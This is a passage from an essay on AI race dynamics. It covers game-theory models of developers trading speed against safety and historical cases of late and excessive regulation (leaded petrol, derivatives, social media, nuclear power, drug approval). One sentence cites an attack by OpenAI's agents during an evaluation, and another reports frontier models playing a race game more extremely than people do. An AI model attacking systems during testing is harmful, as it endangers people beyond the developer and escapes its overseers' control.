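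Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the paper's main example, it is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because countries that find they are far apart in capability compete less hard, and countries that are close gain little by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge can start a race too. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two countries were closely matched and set off the space race. The race to build the atomic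 bomb became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. Once the estimates had narrowed, funding rose sharply and caution declined. These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

They also drop Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, countries take fewer precautions, because a country's own care protects it less when another's carelessness can still cause a disaster. The attack by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation suggests that this is the more realistic case.

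### When rivals can respond to each other

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use knowledge about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading system gets ahead of what people know how to make safe, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does.

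The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

The two limits differ because firms that slow down together each lose some growth but suffer less harm from the other's growth, while a firm that slows down alone gets no such relief. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, the firms are in a stag hunt, and they can move out of it in either direction as the danger changes. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

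This is more hopeful than the first payoff table, but the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would find intolerable. Also, if safety knowledge has fallen far behind, the leader prefers to race forever, because safety knowledge would take too long to catch up and the existing system would stay dangerous in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden systems make pacing harder. If a firm keeps its newest models internal for some time, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals is usually harmful, but they consider a single contest, where a firm that learns it is close to its rival may see that a gamble might succeed. In a continuing contest, knowledge of a rival lets a firm slow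 down without fear of missing the moment when the other speeds up. AI companies release new models every few months, so the continuing contest looks like the better description, at least until one of them expects its next advance to decide the outcome.

A newer study, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), also finds that the number of firms matters. It considers firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects, on average, to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence. Mergers and devices that commit firms to caution can help in some circumstances.

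### Rules that help and rules that only slow things down

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that punishing developers who neglect safety to get ahead of a rival helps only under certain conditions. In their model, two developers need *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*, and earn a smaller benefit *b* in each round. A safe developer gives up *c* per round to work safely. An unsafe one gives up nothing and works *s* times as fast, but it faces a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit. Both developers belong to a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well.

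When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but *s* times as quickly and with a probability *p* of losing it. Safety is therefore better for the pair if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize, and this temptation keeps unsafe work dominant until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, it is both dominant and better for the pair when *p* is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and about 0.78, unsafe work is still dominant even though both would do better with safety. Above 0.78, safety is better for the pair and unsafe work is no longer dominant.

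| Zone | Probability of a setback | What developers end up doing | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

A rule against unsafe work improves the result only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone it changes nothing, and in the innovation zone it suppresses useful speed. Both payoff tables apply within the dilemma zone. From 33% to about 67%, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above that, a developer facing a safe rival prefers to be safe too, but up to 78%, mutual suspicion still tends to lead both to unsafe work.

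With more than two developers in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a single reckless developer can take the prize. In a very long race, the prize is distant and the benefits of each round matter more, so developers may be too cautious for their own collective good. Close monitoring can make this excess caution worse.

A regulator would therefore need to know *s* and *p* before writing a rule, and when a technology is new it usually knows neither. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way round this. Developers may pledge to work safely, and only those who break a pledge are punished. Those who decline to pledge may take risks openly, but developers willing to pledge will then work unsafely against them, so declining brings no speed advantage.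 In simulations, developers mostly stay outside the scheme when the risk is low, mostly pledge and keep their word when it is intermediate, and work safely without needing a pledge when it is high. If punishment is weak, some developers pledge and then work unsafely anyway.

The scheme is attractive because nobody has to measure the risk in advance. But the simulated developers learn which zone they are in by watching who prospers and who suffers setbacks, and nobody could learn that from an extinction. The word "innovation" is also somewhat suspect, because these models measure welfare by the average payoff to developers. On that measure, speed can be worth a one-in-three chance of ruin. If a setback would also hurt other people, the zone in which speed is harmless could be much smaller.

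### People playing the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of this game online in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe work, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe work, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had chosen unsafe work could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

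The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that people who disliked risk would choose unsafe work less often. Unsafe choices were common even at 90%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of these choices. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe work, the odds of switching to unsafe work were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice.

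The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone. It does suggest that greater danger alone may not slow a race as reliably as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier AI models given the same game play more extreme strategies than people do, which is a reason to be cautious about letting them advise on such decisions.

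### Investors, staff, voters and governments

In all these models, a developer is a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. A real company answers to investors, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A company that slowed down alone might lose the money it needs to compete later, so doing so would cost it more than a model of technical progress would suggest. Even a joint slowdown could hurt share prices.

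Staff can push companies to slow down. Employees who cite competitive pressure when they ask for a coordinated slowdown are telling their employers that they would accept one. But several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Although such resignations may embarrass a company that races, they also remove the people most likely to slow it down.

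Public opinion hardly appears in the models either. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Voters can influence a company's speed indirectly by electing governments that change its payoffs.

How much a government would have to do depends on which game the developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 0.5 for racing wouldn't stop the race, because a developer that races alone would still get 3.5, more than the 3 it gets if both slow down. The fine would have to exceed 1. In the stag hunt, the same 0.5 fine lowers how sure each developer must be that the other will slow down, from two thirds to one third. Two developers who were each 60% sure of the other would now slow down.

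## How societies come to regulate too late

A fine for racing works only if a government imposes it in time, and governments have often taken decades to move from the first credible warning about a product to the first binding rule. The causes of delay tend to be the same. The harm appears years after the product and is spread so thinly over so many people that few of them know about it. The producer holds most of the evidence because it has the money, data and access to study the product. Yet the law usually lets a company sell something until somebody proves it dangerous, so critics must prove harm without that evidence. The people who profit are also fewer and better organised than the people at risk. As Collingridge warned, the product is entrenched by the time anyone has proved the harm.

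In 1923 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, calculated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. If the fuel had done ten times that much damage to health, the damage would have come to a little over $3 for each of roughly 110 million Americans. That is too little for most people to lobby over, while the few companies sharing the $36 million had a strong reason to lobby.

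### Leaded petrol

Lead was added to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The surgeon general asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley replied that the company had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been ..." (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

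General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test leaded gasoline on animals. The terms let Ethyl, the company set up to sell the lead additive, comment on and approve drafts, and bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters. In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died within a week, after hallucinations and fits of violence. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

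The bans did not last. At a conference in Washington in May 1925, a doctor who had treated the refinery workers argued for keeping leaded gasoline off the market until somebody proved it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of Ethyl asked whether the country should give up an "apparent gift of God" because some animals had died in experiments. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months to study 252 people, though lead can take years to build up in the body. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to keep studying it. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors ran and paid for all the research on the additive.

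Robert Kehoe led that research while serving as Ethyl's medical director. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless at low levels. Critics pointed out that the second group had been exposed too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples to date the Earth, explained that contamination had spread so far that even the farmers had been exposed. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times the pre-industrial level of lead.

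By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. Kovarik shows that engineers had known of other ways to prevent knocking, including alcohol blends, which two dozen countries were using in 1925. Kovarik also shows that Midgley publicly denied there were alternatives after writing about them himself. The cost of using alcohol instead is less clear. Treating a gallon of petrol took a penny's worth of lead, while contemporary estimates for alcohol ranged from 10 cents to two dollars a gallon.

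The car industry first turned against lead because it ruins catalytic converters, not because it harms health. General Motors planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in other exhaust pollutants. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so a powerful industry that had once profited from lead now needed to get rid of it. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency added a rule to protect health, cutting the average lead in a gallon of gasoline from 2.2 grams to 0.5 over several years. The agency estimated that this would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement put the figure at a million. Ethyl sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The ruling shifted the burden of proof, as the doctor in Washington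 had asked 51 years earlier.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the 2015 threshold for clinical concern, as small children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, and at 5.9 per person for those born between 1966 and 1970. These figures include lead from paint and pipes. No nationally representative blood tests existed before 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans burned. But petrol was a large part of the problem. When refineries halved their use of lead between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

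No parent would notice a loss of five IQ points in a child, but the same loss across a population would more than double the share of people scoring below 70, from 2.3% to 4.8%, if IQ scores follow the usual bell curve around 100.

It took 99 years from the first warning for every country to stop selling leaded petrol. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to sell it, and its stocks ran out by July 2021, as Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reported.

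### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or whether a borrower repays a loan. Two parties arrange an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In 1993 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission exempted many over-the-counter derivatives from its rules. Large losses followed, including one that bankrupted Orange County, California. In 1994 Congress's auditors warned that if one big dealer suddenly failed, it could endanger the other dealers and the whole financial system, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crash.

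On 7 May 1998, Brooksley Born, who then chaired the futures commission, asked publicly whether the derivatives market needed more regulation. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* records that the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission declared their "grave concerns" the same day. They wanted Congress to stop her agency from acting.

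That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management almost defaulted. Born (2011) writes in *Foreword* that the fund held derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by the fund's trading partners. A few weeks later, Congress still blocked Born's agency from regulating the market. Alan Greenspan, the chair of the Federal Reserve, later cited the successful rescue as evidence that the financial system was resilient. A near miss can weaken the case for a rule, because opponents can point out that nothing terrible happened.

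In December 2000 Congress removed nearly all federal oversight of over-the-counter derivatives and overrode the state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The market grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. One of these contracts was the credit default swap, whose seller collects regular premiums and pays out if a borrower defaults. It resembles insurance, but insurers must keep reserves and sellers of swaps did not have to. The insurance group AIG sold $79 billion of this protection on risky mortgage securities without setting money aside. When it could not meet its obligations, the government committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it.

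Derivatives followed the same steps as lead, but faster. Because the trades were private, the dealers held the evidence. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, officials in New York were still trying to find out what its derivatives contracts exposed it to. The financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis. Robert Rubin, the treasury secretary who had denounced Born's move, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had personally agreed with her and that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. The crash finally forced Congress to regulate the market through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, 16 years after its auditors' warning.

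The commission called the law of 2000 "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born sat on the commission, so she helped to judge a dispute she had been part of, and four of the ten commissioners dissented. One of them, Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, asked how the financial industry's influence in Washington could explain similar failures in ten European countries. Michel (2015), in *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, denies that the swaps market was unregulated. Hennessey's question is a good reason not to blame the whole crisis on one American law, but it mostly does not apply to AIG, since a requirement to hold reserves would have limited what the company could sell. The commission also found that regulators had many powers they chose not to use. The Federal Reserve, for instance, could have set mortgage standards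 from 1994. A law passed in time would not have helped much if officials had been just as reluctant to enforce it.

### Social media and children

In 1995 a New York court ruled that an online service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996, before today's social networks existed, with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In 1998 Congress barred websites from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. Most platforms later adopted 13 as their minimum age but did little to check users' ages.

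The American Academy of Pediatrics warned in 2011 that social media exposed children to bullying and might contribute to depression. Researchers have disputed the evidence ever since. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness since the early 2010s. A National Academies committee had concluded in 2023 that existing research did not establish such an effect across the population.

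Small average effects can hide serious harm to a minority. Comparisons between heavy and light users may also share a weakness with Kehoe's study, because a girl who stays off a platform that all her classmates use is still affected by what it does to their friendships. This is a reason to doubt the reassuring studies but not evidence of harm, and someone could make the same argument against almost any popular product.

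Social media companies have better data than academics. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which staff wrote that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without the company's data. Section 230 made such data harder to get, because judges often dismissed lawsuits before companies had to hand over documents.

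Meanwhile, it had become hard for any one child to leave social media. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok alone for four weeks, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up.

Governments have begun to act without waiting for scientists to agree. In 2023 the US surgeon general wrote that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children, which put the burden of proof on the companies. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark, France and Spain have also moved towards age limits. In the United States, families and state governments have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over platform design,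 such as endless feeds, instead of over what users post. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Los Angeles jury also found against YouTube.

Australia's limit came 14 years after the paediatricians' warning. Parental pressure and the leaked documents did more to bring it about than any decisive study. If the effect is as small as Orben and Przybylski estimate, Australia may even have over-regulated.

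### Sudden harm and slow harm

| | First credible warning | Binding rule | Years between | What forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 (US limits on lead) | 51 | Catalytic converters, then new law and independent research |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 1994 | 2010 (Dodd-Frank Act) | 16 | The crash of 2008 |
| Social media and children | 2011 | 2025 (Australian age limit) | 14 | Parents, leaked documents |

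Other starting dates are defensible. Counting from Born's question in 1998, the gap for derivatives is 12 years. But the response to lead would look slow from almost any starting date. The speed of regulation seems to depend more on how visible the harm is than on how large it is. Five deaths in one week led to bans on leaded petrol within days, while the loss of hundreds of millions of IQ points led to no action for half a century. The financial crash was highly visible, and it led to a law in less than two years.

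The European Environment Agency published a second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2013. The two volumes contain many more histories of this kind, on hazards such as mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke. The contributors repeatedly found that there had been more than enough evidence to act earlier and that businesses had been slow or obstructive. They also blamed scientific establishments for resisting new findings, and public institutions for favouring the status quo and the short term.

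The way the agency chose its cases limits what we can conclude from them. The editors picked topics on the advice of a board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health, then sought writers who had long been involved in each one. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, had shown in the 1970s that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, and he spent years defending that work against attacks from the industry. He knew the subject unusually well, but he was hardly neutral. Other experts reviewed the chapters, but review does more to correct factual errors than to correct the choice of topics.

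Most of the cases were also chosen because they were missed hazards, although the second volume includes Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 products attract an early warning and 50 turn out to be dangerous. Someone who read a book about only those 50 might well conclude that early warnings are nearly always right, even though 95% of the warnings were wrong. The agency itself cautioned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause head cancers, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. The histories are therefore good evidence of how delay happens, but not of how often societies regulate too late.

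### What light rules made possible

The Clinton administration, which opposed Born in 1998, took the same approach to the internet. It declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Together with Section 230, this let small companies publish reviews, videos and encyclopedia entries by millions of strangers without checking each one for legal risk. The benefits have been enormous. When the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. The median for email was about $8,400. Few people could have been sure of their answers, but even a tenth of those sums would be a lot for services that are mostly free.

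Defenders of light rules can fairly say that an official in 1998 could not easily have known which lightly regulated market would produce Wikipedia and which would help bring down AIG. A government that had required proof of safety in both markets would have lost a great deal.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the light rules. The European Union gave online services similar but somewhat narrower legal protection in 2000 and produced far fewer large internet companies, so other things, such as investors and a single large market, clearly mattered. Some rules could also have been added without losing the gains. For example, search engines would have been just as useful if social networks had checked their users' ages. The long delay in regulating lead brought society little benefit if the alternatives were as good as Kovarik believes.

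Acemoglu and Lensman's distinction between reversible and irreversible damage matters here too. Australia could add an age limit for social media 29 years after Section 230 without dismantling the internet, but nobody could restore the IQ points that children lost to lead in the 1960s.

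## How societies come to regulate too much

Companies could launch leaded petrol, credit default swaps and Instagram without anyone's permission. When a company needs approval first, governments often make the opposite mistake and regulate too much. Officials take the blame when they approve a harmful product but seldom hear complaints when they delay a useful one. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he could not find any occasion when a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

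People rarely know that they would have gained from a product that regulators blocked or delayed, as with the strep A vaccines that the FDA kept out of human trials. In 1981 the FDA approved the drug timolol for survivors of heart attacks and said it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. If so, roughly 600 to 800 people whom the drug could have saved died during each month of the review.

Rules also accumulate through what is called the regulatory ratchet. Officials add a rule after each scare, and anyone who later removes it risks being blamed for the next accident. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to stop regulating materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year. The average American receives about 620. The commission gave up after people at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges and five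 states banned such waste from their landfills, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

Good projects are especially likely to be blocked when they need many approvals, even if no single body is very strict. Suppose ten bodies must each approve a project, and each rejects one good project in ten. If they decide independently, only about 35% of good projects are approved.

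### Why American reactors became so expensive

Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power. According to IFP, a think tank, American reactors started in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, while those started ten years later cost about nine times as much. The fastest projects took four years in the late 1960s and eight by the mid-1970s, when most took 10 to 15.

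Delay alone makes a plant more expensive, because the builder pays interest on the money already spent. Suppose the labour and materials cost $5 billion, spread evenly over construction, and the builder borrows at 8%. The total cost is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $8.4 billion if it takes twelve.

Changing rules explain part of the rise. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and many new requirements applied to plants that were already half built, so crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. But some of the new rules were overdue. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near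 the San Andreas fault in California.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10% to the labour costs of a new plant and 15% to its material costs, which is small compared with a ninefold rise in costs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

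They were replying to Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who had collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, says the data show no inherent tendency for reactors to become more expensive. Costs and delays rose sharply at American plants under construction in 1979, though not at every one. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Builders under the same national regulator could evidently get very different results.

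Koomey and his co-authors reply that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s on, and that the figures would look worse if they included interest. They are right about the trend. But both sides agree that costs depend heavily on each country's institutions, so the American experience was not inevitable.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to work out how much each cause added to the cost of building nuclear plants. For one standard design, 72% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally, and it dropped suddenly in the year after Three Mile Island.

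For one part of the plant, the containment building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, they traced the rise in cost from 1976 to 2017 to its causes:

- About 30% came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work.
- About 30% came from research and development that changed designs and procedures, partly for safety.
- The remaining 40% or so came from worsening performance on site for other reasons, such as low morale and poor management of supplies.

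Regulation probably caused more than the first 30%, since some of the redesign was for safety and constant changes to the rules may have hurt morale. But this building made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so the split may not hold for the rest of the plant.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Many critics blame ALARA, the requirement by nuclear regulators that plants keep people's exposure to radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Even a plant that meets the legal limit must reduce exposure further if it reasonably can. The principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

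Critics of ALARA worry that no level of safety is ever enough. If nuclear power became cheaper, its owners could afford more protection, and regulators could then call more protection reasonable until the price advantage was gone. This could happen, but IFP points out that every country has adopted ALARA. The US Navy has adopted it too, and has often kept the cost of its nuclear submarines under control. ALARA therefore cannot be the only cause of high American costs, although American regulators may have applied it more strictly than others.

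### France, South Korea and China

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that costs diverge widely between countries. The table combines its findings with the Breakthrough Institute's data on South Korea.

| | Construction cost per unit of capacity | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | Stricter and changing rules, little standardisation, rising labour and material costs |
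| France | At least doubled over the same period | A move to larger, more complex reactors of national design |
| South Korea | Fell steadily | Imported designs, and one company that designs, builds and runs every plant |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stayed roughly flat | Domestic suppliers, stable rules, cheap state finance |

South Korea and China, the two success stories, have the weakest data. South Korea's figures come from the company that runs its reactors, without an independent audit, and outsiders have verified few of China's figures. China's short construction times, usually five to six years, are harder to dispute.

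After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, China adopted more advanced safety features for its nuclear reactors and its construction costs stayed stable, so neglect of safety alone does not explain those costs. France, which built reactors faster and more cheaply than the United States, was careful about when it changed a design. The head of its state electricity company said that engineers with a clever idea had to save it for the next series of reactors. A strict rule that stays the same during construction may cost less than a mild one that changes.

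Lang (2017) calculates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if the trends of the 1950s and 1960s had continued. This estimate is probably far too optimistic, because the early fall in American costs came from small demonstration plants and reactors sold at a fixed price. Koomey's group considers those plants a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

### Deaths from closing reactors

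Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident, and the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used a statistical model to estimate how German power stations would have run up to 2017 if no reactors had closed. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and that the total cost of the phase-out was about $12 billion a year. Even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and nuclear waste were far below that cost.

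These numbers are uncertain. A second method, using readings from pollution monitors near power stations, gave about half as much harm to health, equivalent to roughly 540 deaths a year. In the 2022 published version, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to believe that the benefits exceeded the costs.

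Germany could also have prevented many of these deaths by burning less coal. The deaths are therefore evidence that it regulated coal smoke too little, as well as evidence that it regulated reactors too much. The reactor policy was still popular, with 81% of residents in favour in 2015.

Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and all its reactors had stopped within 14 months of it (World Nuclear News, *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*). Electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. They attributed 1,232 of the accident's deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation, so most of its toll also came from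 a safety measure.

The comparison requires extending the estimates to the whole country. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), omits the comparison but keeps the finding about deaths in cold weather.

### Drug approval

Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company that wanted to sell it there for better evidence that it was safe. Congress reacted in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, because the drug worked as a sedative and Kelsey had blocked it under the existing safety law.

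The economist Sam Peltzman studied the law's effects in 1973. The number of new drugs per year had fallen from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it. He calculated that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs, since fewer were appearing in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. The American requirement also removed a lot of useless medicine. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443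 products ineffective.

Some of the delay was unnecessary. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the deadlines may have done some harm, since Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

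Regulators also have to decide how much proof to demand, and having more reviewers cannot settle that. In a standard trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would do the least harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, that chance was 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

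Suppose 100 drugs for a deadly cancer reach a final trial and 20 of them work. If the trials are large enough to detect 80% of the working drugs at the usual standard, the regulator approves 16 drugs that work and 2 that do not. If it relaxes the standard so that 25% of useless drugs pass, it approves almost all 20 working drugs and about 20 useless ones. A patient with months to live might well prefer the second list. Someone with a milder disease and a good existing treatment would have more to lose from a useless drug. By this reasoning, a single standard for all diseases is too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

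### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues described it in 2000. The World Health Organization has long estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. No country let farmers grow the rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

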